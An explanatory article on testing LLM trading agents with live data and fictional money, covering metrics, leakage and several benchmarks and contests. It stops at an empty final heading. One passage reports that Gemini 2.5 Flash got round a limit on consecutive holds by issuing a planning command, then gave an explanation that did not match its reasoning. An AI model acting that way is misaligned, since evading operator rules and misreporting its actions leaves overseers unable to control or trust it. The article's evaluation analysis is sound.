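# Testing autonomous economic agents on live data with fictional money

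## How a test with live data and fictional money works

An autonomous economic agent is a software system that buys, sells, invests or runs a business on someone's behalf without asking that person to approve each step. Fetch.ai, a company that makes tools for building such systems, says in its *AEA framework documentation* that an agent acts for its owner "with limited or no interference" and aims to generate economic value for them. Economists tend to define the term more broadly. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, includes any system that can search, negotiate and make transactions for the person or firm that deploys it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an owner instructing an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

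Most recent autonomous economic agents consist of a large language model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that handles prompts, tools, memory, schedules and limits on orders. Before giving an agent a bank account, its owner can use a fictional-money test to estimate how it would perform. The test connects the agent to current prices, news or sales figures and lets it spend money that exists only in the tester's ledger. Human traders have long practised this way and call it paper trading.

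### Four kinds of test

Testers can choose among four set-ups, which differ in how much of the agent's surroundings is real. Counterparties are the people or firms on the other side of a trade.

| Test | Data | Clock | Counterparties | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed simulation | Invented | Simulated, often faster than real time | Software | Fictional |
| Backtest | Real but old | Replayed | None; the historical record stands in for them | Fictional |
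| Fictional-money test | Real and current | Real | None, or a simulated exchange | Fictional |
| Real-money test | Real and current | Real | Real | Real |

In a closed simulation, the tester's software generates the prices, customers and suppliers. In Vending-Bench, a well-known example, a language model manages a simulated vending machine. *EcoGym* (2026) extends the approach to several simulated businesses with no fixed end date. The results depend on how the tester builds the simulated people. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which agents' success on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

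A backtest feeds recorded data to the agent as if it were arriving now. *StockBench* (2025), for instance, replays stock prices, company fundamentals and headlines from March to July 2025. In *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 27 papers on the subject and found that backtests were the normal method.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, tested trading methods in a backtest, then with paper trading, then with real money. They compare these stages by temporal realism, which is whether the future is still unknown when the agent decides, and execution realism, which concerns what happens to an order after the agent places it. A test with fictional money has as much temporal realism as one with real money, because nobody can look up tomorrow's prices, but its execution realism depends on how accurately the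 tester simulates the market.

The four set-ups can't be strictly ranked by realism, though. Customers in a closed simulation can react when the agent raises its prices, if the tester has programmed them to, but customers in recorded data or a live feed can't, because they never see the agent's prices.

The term "live trading" also has two meanings. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) uses it for simulated trades at current prices, while Yu, Zhou and colleagues reserve it for trades with real capital. A headline about an agent's live trading profits could therefore refer to simulated or real profits.

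### One round of the test

A round begins when the agent receives new data. In LiveTradeBench, this consists of its current holdings, the latest prices and a batch of recent news articles. Testers disagree about how much information to provide. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives every agent the same starting capital and the same daily package of prices and summarised news, so that no agent can do better because it happened to find a better article. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supplies little beyond prices, holdings and a set of tools, and the agent has to find the rest. This is closer to an analyst's job, but it makes failures harder to diagnose, since a bad trade may come from bad research or from bad judgement about good research.

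In the test that Qian and colleagues built, the agent then gives a one-word decision for each asset each day (buy, sell or hold), and all agents trade at the same fixed time. In LiveTradeBench, the agent instead sets the percentage of the portfolio to hold in each asset, with cash counted as an asset and the percentages adding up to 100.

Next, the tester has to turn the agent's decision into a fill, which is the execution of an order at a stated price and quantity. A real exchange fills an order by matching it with somebody else's, but a fictional order has no counterparty, so the tester needs a rule for how it would have been filled. The simplest rule fills the whole order at a price taken directly from the feed. This assumes there is no slippage, which is the difference between the price an agent expected and the price at which its order was filled. It also assumes there is no market impact,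 which is the movement in price that the order itself causes. Yu, Li and You defend the second assumption by arguing that one agent's orders would make a negligible difference to the heavily traded assets they use.

Brokers and exchanges offer more elaborate versions. According to Alpaca's *Paper Trading* guide, the online broker's practice accounts work like its real ones, except that orders never go to an exchange and the software simulates fills from real-time quotes. Interactive Brokers' help article *I Received an Execution in my Paper Trader Account* explains that simulated prices cannot exactly match real ones because the broker has to simulate the exchange's role as well as the trader's. Yu, Zhou and colleagues sent their simulated orders to a practice environment run by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. They charged 0.10% on each ordinary purchase or sale and 0.05% on each trade in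 a short position, which is a bet that a price will fall. They took short positions through perpetual futures, which are leveraged contracts with no expiry date. Holders of these contracts make regular funding payments to one another, which keep the contract's price near the asset's.

After the fill, the tester's software updates the ledger. Cash goes down by the cost of a purchase and holdings go up by the quantity, and the next observation shows the agent its new position. The tester also uses the ledger to enforce a budget, because the agent could otherwise keep spending money that a real account would not contain. In AI-Trader, the system rejects an order that costs more than the available cash and has the agent reconsider. It also applies the rule that investors buy Chinese A-shares in multiples of 100.

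### Keeping score

The basic quantity is the value of the portfolio, which is holdings times prices, added up over all assets:

$$V_t = \sum_i q_{i,t}\, p_{i,t}$$

Here *q* is the number of units of asset *i* at time *t* and *p* is the price of one unit. Cash counts as an asset whose price is always 1.

Suppose the ledger starts at $10,000 and the agent puts 60% into a share priced at $100. If the order fills at that price and there are no fees, the agent has 60 shares and $4,000 in cash. If the share then rises to $105, the ledger shows 60 × $105 + $4,000 = $10,300. The $300 gain is only a ledger entry, and no one has paid or lost real money.

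The fill rule can change this result. If the price had reached $101 by the time of the fill, $6,000 would have bought about 59.4 shares, and the final balance would have been about $10,238. In LiveTradeBench, for example, the agent chooses its allocation after seeing one set of prices, and the software carries it out at the next set.

Without fees, rebalancing doesn't change the portfolio's total value. At $105 each, the shares make up about 61.2% of the portfolio. An agent whose target is still 60% sells $120 worth of them, and the ledger total remains $10,300.

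Cumulative return is the overall gain or loss as a fraction of the starting value:

$$CR = \frac{V_T - V_0}{V_0}$$

The agent's return in the example is 3%. Whether that is good depends on how the market did. The share rose 5%, so an agent that had put all its money into it would have made $500. Testers therefore usually report the agent's return alongside that of a passive benchmark, such as buying and holding an index fund. Some also report alpha, the return beyond what would be expected from the portfolio's exposure to market movements.

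An agent can also make money by taking reckless risks that happen to come off. The Sharpe ratio is a partial correction for this. It divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility of returns:

$$SR = \frac{\bar r - r_f}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{(r_1-\bar r)^2 + \dots + (r_T-\bar r)^2}{T-1}$$

Here *r̄* is the average return per period, *r_f* is the return on a riskless investment over the same period, and *σ* is the volatility, measured as the standard deviation of returns. An agent that averages 0.10% a day, when the risk-free rate is 0.01% a day and volatility is 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.09. Analysts usually annualize this by multiplying it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year. Stock markets open on about 252 days a year, which gives an annual ratio of 1.43. Cryptocurrency markets trade 365 days a year, so the same daily ratio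 gives 1.72. Anyone comparing Sharpe ratios across markets needs to know which convention the tester used.

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a fraction of the peak:

$$MDD = \max_{t}\;\frac{\max_{s\le t} V_s - V_t}{\max_{s\le t} V_s}$$

If the agent keeps its 60 shares and the price drops from $105 to $98, the ledger falls from $10,300 to $9,880. The cumulative return is now −1.2%, but the drawdown is about 4.1% because it is measured from the $10,300 peak. Conventions for reporting drawdown also vary. Fan and colleagues report it as a negative percentage, while Ding and colleagues' formula gives an amount of money, here $420.

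A test's score may not follow from its ledger, so the two are worth comparing. Qian and colleagues compute each day's return by multiplying the asset's percentage price change by 1 for buy, −1 for sell and 0 for hold, so an agent that holds earns nothing that day. Yet they describe a hold as keeping the current position, which would go on gaining or losing value. In a rising market, an agent that buys and then holds would rank very differently under the two definitions.

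### The same test in a shop

The same cycle can be used outside finance. In a test of an agent that runs a shop, the feed would carry a real store's sales, stock levels and suppliers' current prices. The agent would decide what to order and what to charge, but its decisions would go only to the ledger and would not affect the real store's stock or prices.

Suppose the agent starts with $500 and orders 100 cans of a drink at a supplier's current price of $1. That day the real shop sells 40 cans at $2 each. If the agent has set the same price and the rules allow same-day delivery, the tester can credit it with those 40 sales. It then has $480 in cash and 60 cans worth $60 at cost, for a total of $540. The tester has to write rules that wouldn't be needed on a stock exchange. For example, an agent that ordered only 30 cans should get credit for at most 30 sales, and stock shouldn't appear in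 the ledger before a supplier could have delivered it.

An agent that changes a $2 price to $2.20 is harder to test. The feed shows how many people bought at $2 but not how many would have bought at $2.20, so the tester must either forbid the change or estimate how buyers would respond.

### Resemblance, prediction and leakage

The ecological validity of a test is the degree to which behaviour in it predicts behaviour in the setting it represents. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for something narrower, how useful a perceptual cue is for predicting a property of the world. People later used it for a general concern about laboratory experiments. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, a critique of the term, quotes Neisser's well-known version of this concern, that an experiment may differ so much from everyday life that its results are irrelevant to what the researcher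 hoped to explain.

A test can resemble the real setting without predicting what happens there. Clinical psychologists call the resemblance verisimilitude, and *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of tests for people with schizophrenia, describes it as a matter of judgement with no empirical indicator. Fictional-money tests have plenty of verisimilitude because the prices, news and pace are real. Showing that they also predict real-money results requires running the same agent with fictional and real money over the same period, as Yu, Zhou and colleagues did with four trading methods. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested, could make the tests less predictive. An agent that has worked out its money is fictional might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

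People who write about these tests also worry about "leakage", a word they use for two unrelated problems. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a helpful way to separate them. It describes whole economies of AI agents as sandboxes and defines a sandbox's permeability as the extent to which events outside can influence the inside, and vice versa. In a single test, the two directions of influence raise different concerns.

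Look-ahead leakage occurs when knowledge of what happened after the test date reaches the agent. This knowledge usually comes from training data. If a model has read about a market crash in its training corpus, it isn't forecasting when it sells the day before. A search tool can also leak later information by returning an article from the following week, which is why AI-Trader restricts searches to material available up to the current time in the test. In a test with live data, later events haven't happened yet, so they can't be in the training data or the search results. A small amount of leakage is still possible if the ledger uses outdated prices. If an agent reads a news item at 10:05 and the ledger fills its order at the 10:00 price, the agent is trading with five minutes of hindsight.

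Spillover is any effect of a test on people, markets or systems outside it. A closed simulation lets nothing in or out. A fictional-money test lets in current information but is supposed to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside. Keeping the money in a ledger only stops the agent's orders from reaching the real market. An agent with an email tool and an instruction to find a cheaper supplier may well write to a real company, where an employee will spend time replying.

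## The case for live data with fictional money

The main argument for testing an agent on live data is that no model can have been trained on tomorrow's prices. This matters especially for language models, whose training data includes much of what people wrote about the past. Live data also includes unexpected events that testers would otherwise have to invent. With fictional money, nobody loses real money when an agent trades badly, and a tester can run dozens of agents through the same day at the same prices.

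### How a backtest can reward memory

Suppose a tester replays 2022 with a model whose training data ends in February 2026. The software can keep later prices and articles out of the agent's inputs, but the model has already been trained on years of later writing about how technology shares fell in 2022. If the agent sells its technology shares in January, the tester can't tell from the ledger whether the decision came from the data or from memory. Even a vague association between a company and a bad year could influence the model's choices.

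In *Time Travel is Cheating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) use "time travel" to mean testing a model on markets from before its training cutoff, and they built a live test called DeepFund to prevent it. DeepSeek-V3's training data ran to July 2024, so a test on 2021–2023 would cover markets already described in that data. Cutoffs also differ between models (GPT-4o's was October 2023), so a replay of past markets can help one model more than another, making both the returns and the ranking unreliable.

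Dates show only that a model could remember a period, not how much of it the model does remember. To measure that, Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The model's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The model also got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.55, which is compatible with no foresight. Market conditions also differed between the two periods, so the drop isn't a pure measure of memory, but a model given no data shouldn't be able to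 get anywhere near 0.69 without remembering the period.

A tester can also leak future information into a test by handling the data carelessly. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock for one day after a headline about strong earnings or a raised outlook, and bet against it after the opposite news. When headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). When the rule saw each headline only at its publication time and traded at the next market opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the market had closed. Matching by date let the rule trade on them at a closing price set before they were published.

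Testers have tried to repair backtests, with partial success. Some replay only the months after a model's training cutoff, as StockBench does, but this requires knowing the cutoff. Developers report no cutoff for four of the eight models in *LiveOption* (2026), a test of options trading on data from 2025. Another approach is to filter the agent's web searches. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a language model that screens out pages that are too recent or reveal the answer, but this can't remove anything from the forecasting model's own weights. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tests for memorised outcomes with 50 counterfactual scenarios for each asset. It reports severe leakage in language models specialised for finance and less, but still some, in systems with several agents.

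Many researchers don't address the problem of model memory. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 papers. Model memory was relevant to 16 of them, and 11 of those reported nothing about it. The sample was hand-picked, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

A live test avoids all of this repair work. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) treats leakage as a serious limitation of backtests with language models, but not of agents that run live. Some backtests have added a live mode for the same reason. *PortBench* (2026), a portfolio-management benchmark, has one because its historical data may overlap with models' training data. Six models ran in that mode for 12 trading days in July 2026.

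The protection holds only if every decision comes before its outcome, and DeepFund's results show how hard this is to verify from outside. Li and colleagues report that nine models each managed a fictional $100,000 from 17 March to 17 April 2025. But they list April 2025 as the release date of four of the nine, including GPT-4.1, so at least part of those four records was presumably a replay of past data. Xu and colleagues also note that the dates are inconsistent. Three of the four models have a stated training cutoff of January 2025 or earlier, so memory is an unlikely explanation for their results, but "live" does not accurately describe the whole test.

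In DeepFund, Grok 3 mini Beta gained 1.1% and the other eight models lost between 1.9% and 8.1%. The S&P 500 lost 6.9% over the same month, and seven of the nine models did better than that, so these losses don't prove that earlier backtests were inflated. A direct test would run the same agents on a period before their training cutoffs and compare those returns with the live ones.

### Surprises, costs and shared days

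Live data exposes agents to events that a tester would otherwise have to invent. Early that April, the US government announced heavy tariffs on global imports, then paused them. On 9 April, Apple's share price rose from $172.42 to $198.85, and neither of the two agents that Li and colleagues studied closely had anticipated the rise. The designer of a closed simulation could program a crash and a rebound, but would first have to think of them, then decide how each company would react and write news stories to match. In a live feed, the prices, news and official statements already fit together because they reflect the same events.

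With real money, the nine DeepFund accounts would have needed $900,000 in capital and would have lost about $42,700 between them. The test with fictional money cost about $100 in fees for models, data and a database. Testers can therefore try agents that nobody would trust with real money, including ones they expect to fail.

Fictional orders also don't compete with one another. If twenty agents trading real money all want the same shares, some will get a worse price than others, but a ledger can give them all the same price. Agents running on the same days also face the same news and market, so a tester can compare them without wondering whether one had easier conditions. This requires the agents to run at the same time, and as Wang points out, a model released later can never trade the days on which an existing leaderboard is based.

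### LiveTradeBench

Yu and colleagues made the fullest use of this in LiveTradeBench, where 21 models traded for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. They describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions by someone who can't see everything that matters:

$$\mathcal{E} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{T}, \Omega \rangle$$

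𝒮 is the set of possible states of the market, including features that no trader sees directly. 𝒜 is the set of actions available to the agent, and 𝒪 is the set of observations it might receive. 𝒯 describes how one state leads to the next, and Ω describes how the true state produces what the agent sees. An observation on day *t* consists of holdings **q**, prices **p** and news **c**, and an action is a list of target percentages **a**. When new prices arrive, the ledger updates in two steps:

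$$v_{t+1} = \mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{p}_{t+1}, \qquad q_{t+1}^{(i)} = \frac{a_t^{(i)}\, v_{t+1}}{p_{t+1}^{(i)}}$$

The first equation values the old holdings at the new prices. The second splits that total by the agent's chosen percentages and converts each portion into units of the corresponding asset *i*. The allocation changes the holdings **q** but never the prices **p**, so all 21 agents faced the same market.

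The agents traded in two markets. The first had 15 large US stocks from several sectors, such as Apple, JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and Johnson & Johnson, plus cash. The second had ten contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on questions such as whether the United States would enter a recession in 2025. Each contract has a YES side and a NO side, and the price of a side reflects the probability that traders assign to it. These contracts are much more volatile than large stocks, because a YES share bought at 20 cents doubles in value if opinion moves to 40% and loses half its value if opinion moves to 10%.

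The agents could not borrow or bet against a stock. Yu and colleagues gave each agent the same scaffold, with tools for collecting prices and news and a memory of recent observations, so that differences in results would come from the models.

All 21 models made money on stocks, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. On Polymarket, 17 lost money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained 20.5% there, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 lost 57.6%. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on stocks but lost 33.7% on Polymarket. Across the models, Sharpe ratios in one market had almost no correlation with Sharpe ratios in the other.

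General ability was no better at predicting trading returns. Yu and colleagues compared returns with scores from LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people to vote between pairs of answers. The rank correlation was 0.054 for stocks, which is essentially no relationship, and −0.38 for Polymarket. The negative correlation is only weak evidence that models with better chat scores trade worse on Polymarket, because with 21 models a rank correlation needs to be about 0.43 in either direction to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

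Yu and colleagues conclude that live trading measures something ordinary benchmarks miss. But the low correlation between trading returns and chat scores could also be due to luck. If 50 days of returns are mostly luck, they won't correlate with chat scores, returns in another market, or much else.

### A test for guesswork

To rule out the possibility that the agents were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each agent had acted late. For a delay of two days, Wednesday's return comes from the portfolio the agent held on Monday. For a delay of *k* days:

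$$r_t^{(k)} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_{t-k} \cdot (\mathbf{p}_{t+1} - \mathbf{p}_t)}{\mathbf{q}_{t-k} \cdot \mathbf{p}_t}, \qquad \Delta_k = CR^{(k)} - CR^{(0)}$$

*CR*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the cumulative return from compounding the delayed daily returns, and Δ*ₖ* is the gain or loss from the delay. If an agent picks its portfolio at random each day, an old portfolio should do as well on average as a new one, so Δ*ₖ* should be near zero. If the agent responds to current information, an old portfolio should do worse, so Δ*ₖ* should be negative. The test needs no further trading because the ledger assumes that the agents' orders don't affect prices, so anyone with the records can calculate what a different portfolio would have earned.

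Yu and colleagues tried delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days. On Polymarket, average performance fell by about 2% as the delay grew. On stocks, a two-day delay improved it by 0.03%. They conclude that the agents weren't guessing in either market, but the stock result gives little support for this. An agent whose decisions are just as good two days later may have a sensible long-term portfolio, or it may simply own stocks in a rising market.

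The paper's formula also calculates *CR*⁽ᵏ⁾ over a window that omits *k* days at each end, so a 16-day delay leaves only 18 of the 50 days. If the formula was applied as written, delay would appear to reduce returns in a rising market even for an agent that bought once and never traded again, since the shorter window would miss some of the gains. The Polymarket result is harder to dismiss on these grounds because most agents were losing money there, and a shorter window should have reduced their losses.

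### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

LiveTradeBench holds the scaffold fixed and varies the model. In Agent Market Arena, Qian and colleagues varied both. They combined four agent designs with five models and had each combination trade two stocks, Tesla and the drug company BioMarin, and two cryptocurrencies, Bitcoin and Ether. After a warm-up on data from May to July 2025, the agents traded from 1 August to 30 September.

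The designs differ in how they divide the work. InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory of its past trades. TradeAgent imitates a trading firm, with analysts who debate and a risk manager who checks the result. HedgeFundAgent combines signals from sixteen sub-agents, some of which imitate famous investors. DeepFundAgent, adapted from DeepFund, uses news, technical indicators and its own trading history.

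Qian and colleagues found that changing an agent's design affected returns far more than changing the model. On Tesla, for example, GPT-4.1 gained 40.8% as InvestorAgent and lost 38.7% as TradeAgent. If this held generally, an agent's owner would learn little from rankings of models and would need to test the whole system.

However, the finding depends heavily on HedgeFundAgent, whose results on each of the four assets are identical to two decimal places for all five models. Qian and colleagues credit the design's hierarchy with reducing differences between models. The five models would have had to make equivalent decisions for two months to produce these results, so an error in the test or the records seems at least as likely an explanation.

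In the published returns for Tesla, the best and worst designs for a given model differ by an average of 58 percentage points, while the best and worst models for a given design differ by an average of 30. Without HedgeFundAgent, those averages are 42 and 40, and on the other three assets the gap between models is slightly larger than the gap between designs. This comparison slightly understates the effect of design, because the three remaining designs have fewer chances to produce an extreme result than the five models do. The results are still evidence that design and model both matter, but that is a much less surprising finding.

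Another live test, AI-Trader, offers some independent support for the importance of the scaffold. Fan and colleagues had six models trade the stocks in the Nasdaq-100 index every hour from 1 October to 7 November 2025. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 8.4%, the second-best result, while GPT-5 gained 1.6%, slightly less than an index fund's 1.9%. The two models' order was reversed in LiveTradeBench, whose final weeks overlap with this period. GPT-5 came third out of 21 on stocks there, and DeepSeek-V3.1 came sixteenth.

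The two tests even produced conflicting evidence about how DeepSeek-V3.1 handled a single day. On 10 October, President Trump threatened "massive tariffs" on Chinese goods, and the Nasdaq fell by more than 3%. Fan and colleagues describe how the model found the news, cut its technology holdings from about 99% to 70% of the portfolio and moved money into consumer staples, utilities and cash. Yu and colleagues name the same model as one of the worst performers that day. The agent had more chances to react in AI-Trader, which ran on an hourly schedule, than in LiveTradeBench, which ran on a daily one. The two tests also used different sets of stocks and different tools. An owner who read only one of these papers would get a wrong idea of how reliably the model handles a shock.

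### Other markets and more recent models

AI-Trader also tested agents on 50 large Chinese stocks, where none beat the index, and on ten cryptocurrencies during a two-week crash in November. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only agent that lost less than the cryptocurrency index, partly because it kept as much as 41% of its portfolio in cash. Fan and colleagues conclude that general intelligence doesn't automatically make a model a good trader.

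They also state that AI-Trader has "real economic consequences", which is misleading because its trading tool only updates a record of holdings and cash. Its price and search tools refer to the "current simulated time", and software of this kind can run on a past date as easily as on today's. Evidence that a result is free of leakage therefore has to come from a record of when the agent made each decision.

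The models in these tests are now old. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* covers newer ones over six weeks of currency trading from April 2026. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each started with $100,000 and the same data, tools and limits on borrowing. They could trade major currency pairs, a stock index and precious metals. Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%, while the GPT and GLM models roughly broke even.

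Neither more frequent trading nor heavier borrowing led to higher returns. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, whereas Qwen made between 500 and 800. DeepSeek and Gemini both borrowed more heavily. The university also found that the ranking by returns didn't fully match its earlier ranking of models by reasoning ability.

HKU Business School's announcement calls this "live trading" but doesn't specify whether the $100,000 accounts held real or simulated money. The phrase can mean either, so the result shouldn't count as evidence about real-money performance.

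The table compares the agents' cumulative returns, in percent, with a passive benchmark (an index or the traded asset itself).

| Test and market | Period | Agents | Best | Worst | Passive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFund, five US stocks | Mar–Apr 2025 | 9 | 1.1 | −8.1 | −6.9 |
| LiveTradeBench, US stocks | Aug–Oct 2025 | 21 | 6.3 | 1.8 | Not listed |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Aug–Oct 2025 | 21 | 20.5 | −57.6 | Not listed |
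| Agent Market Arena, Tesla | Aug–Sep 2025 | 20 | 40.8 | −38.7 | 46.9 |
| Agent Market Arena, BioMarin | Aug–Sep 2025 | 20 | 23.7 | −13.9 | −6.9 |
| Agent Market Arena, Bitcoin | Aug–Sep 2025 | 20 | 5.0 | −14.5 | 0.7 |
| Agent Market Arena, Ether | Aug–Sep 2025 | 20 | 39.7 | −13.1 | 18.6 |
| AI-Trader, US stocks | Oct–Nov 2025 | 6 | 9.6 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| AI-Trader, Chinese stocks | Oct–Nov 2025 | 6 | 1.3 | −3.9 | 1.7 |
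| AI-Trader, cryptocurrencies | Nov 2025 | 6 | −12.2 | −18.6 | −14.3 |
| HKU, mainly currencies | From Apr 2026 | 10 | 9.9 | −15.1 | Not listed |

Guo (2026) surveyed the field in *Agentic Quantitative Trading* and concluded, much as the builders of these tests did, that strong models and good forecasters don't reliably trade well under live conditions. That is a good reason to test an agent in live conditions before trusting it, but it doesn't show that a given live test can identify the good traders.

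### Late, duplicated and wrong news

One objection to live data is that nobody has had time to clean it. A news service may deliver an article late or send the same story five times, and the story may be false. If an agent fails under these conditions, the cause may be the tester's feed.

Agent Market Arena collects news from several services and from social media, where the same event often appears repeatedly. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, merges the material into a daily summary so that an agent doesn't mistake repetition for importance. To check the summaries, Qian and colleagues had two annotators grade 20 days of them for stocks and 20 days for cryptocurrencies. The annotators assessed whether the news belonged to the right date, whether it covered the major events and whether the summary had introduced any bias.

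The two annotators marked down seven cases for dates, because a current link led to an article whose content was one or two days old. They marked down four for coverage, mainly because the summary left out minor developments such as a company's change of name. They found no added bias. If each case was a separate summary, 17.5% of the 40 contained late news and 10% were incomplete. If the count treats the two annotators' grades separately, the rates are half as high. Qian and colleagues also report figures of 87.5% for dates, 92.5% for coverage and 100% for bias, but they present these as agreement between the annotators, so they aren't accuracy rates. The annotators compared the summaries with the published news and didn't check whether that news was true.

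Late news does less damage to a live test than early news does to a backtest, because an article that arrives two days late can't reveal the future. Wang applies the same principle when replaying old headlines, showing a headline late if its timestamp is doubtful. When all the agents share a feed, a delay affects all of them, so it distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts their returns. The returns are still informative if the agent will use the same feed once it has real money, since it will face the same delays. But if its owner will pay for a faster feed, the test may underestimate the agent.

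Agents have to deal with false or misleading news anyway, and a live test can show how they do it. Fan and colleagues cite 24 October 2025, when the Shanghai Composite index reached a ten-year high. DeepSeek-V3.1 had moved into energy and bank shares and missed most of the rise. They trace the decision to a single news report that described the market as a "structural slow bull", which the agent accepted without checking other sources. This is a plausible reading of the agent's written reasoning, but such reasoning doesn't always show what caused a decision.

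In LiveTradeBench, agents cite news in their explanations more often than price history or current holdings. Yet when Wang removed the headlines from replays with two models, or replaced them with headlines about a different company, the agents earned just as much. If live agents behave the same way, live news would contribute little to their returns, and a few late articles would hardly affect their scores.

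## The case for testing with real money

An agent in a fictional-money test sees a real market, but its orders never reach anyone. Nof1, the start-up behind a trading contest called Alpha Arena, accepts paper trading as "a useful baseline" in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, but argues that it misses execution problems, adverse selection and accountability. Adverse selection is the tendency for others to trade with you when they know something you don't. If an agent offers to buy Bitcoin at $108,000, the person most eager to sell may have just seen bad news. A fictional-money test misses this risk because nobody takes the other side of the agent's orders.

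Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, add that real trades are irreversible, that fees accumulate and that other traders react to the same signals. A tester can reset a fictional ledger after a large loss, but a real loss leaves the agent with less to trade and the tester with less to spend on the next test.

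These are claims about the environment, and they could all be true even if an agent behaved identically with real and fictional money. Alpha Arena provides no evidence for the separate claim that an agent behaves differently because its money is real. Nof1 showed its models account information consisting of cash, positions and returns, which a ledger of fictional money could supply in the same format.

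Real money may also change how the people around the agent behave, and they are part of its environment. Users who have deposited their own savings may write more careful instructions, and testers may build better safeguards. Customers may bargain harder for something they will keep.

### Alpha Arena

From 18 October to 3 November 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. They traded on Hyperliquid, an exchange whose public records let outsiders verify each trade and copy it. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. It could open, hold or close a position, and it chose the size, leverage and exit plan.

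Nof1 published one trade in detail. On 19 October, with Bitcoin at $107,982.50, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ordered 0.62 of a bitcoin with 20-fold leverage, putting up about $3,350 for a position worth about $67,000. The order filled at $108,026, 0.04% higher, which cost an extra $27. The model kept the position through 443 consecutive decisions over almost 16 hours, until Bitcoin reached the target of $111,000 and the position closed automatically. The 2.8% rise earned about $1,840 before fees, or 55% of the money put up. The model had also set a stop-loss 1.5% below the purchase price, which would have meant a loss of about $1,030.

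Reports of the final balances differ, most visibly for GPT-5. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) lists it with $4,126 left, a loss of 59%, while Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a loss of $6,267, or 63%. The larger loss is almost certainly correct. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the contests, gives 62.66%, and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* cites the organisers for a loss of more than 62%. ForkLog also noted that its list showed better results than the contest's website.

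| Model | Final balance, from Protos | Return | Final balance, from ForkLog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | 22.3% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | 4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −30.8% | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45.3% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −56.7% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −62.7% | $4,126 |

By Protos' figures, the six models together lost $16,829, or 28% of their starting money. But on 27 October, a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had each roughly doubled their money.

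Nof1 blames fees for much of the losses in its early trial runs, when the models traded too often for tiny gains. Fees explain less of the final result. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, less than a quarter of what it lost. Qwen won despite paying more in fees, $1,654 on only 43 trades, because its positions were much larger.

The models also had recognisable trading styles. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Qwen took the largest positions and reported the highest confidence, and GPT-5 reported the lowest. Confidence seemed unrelated to results. Nof1 saw these patterns in several trial runs as well as the contest, so they are better supported than the final ranking.

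Small changes to the prompt could have large effects. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though a note explained the order, and so got the direction of the market wrong. Using both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made some models hesitate. In another trial, Nof1 allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash no more than three holds in a row. The model issued a planning command to break the sequence, gave a bland explanation that didn't match its internal reasoning, and went back to holding.

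These findings are useful to anyone building a trading agent, but Nof1 could have made all of them with a ledger, because none depends on what happened to an order after the model placed it. The $27 of slippage does depend on that, although a practice account that used the latest quote at the time of the order might have captured some of it.

### Later contests

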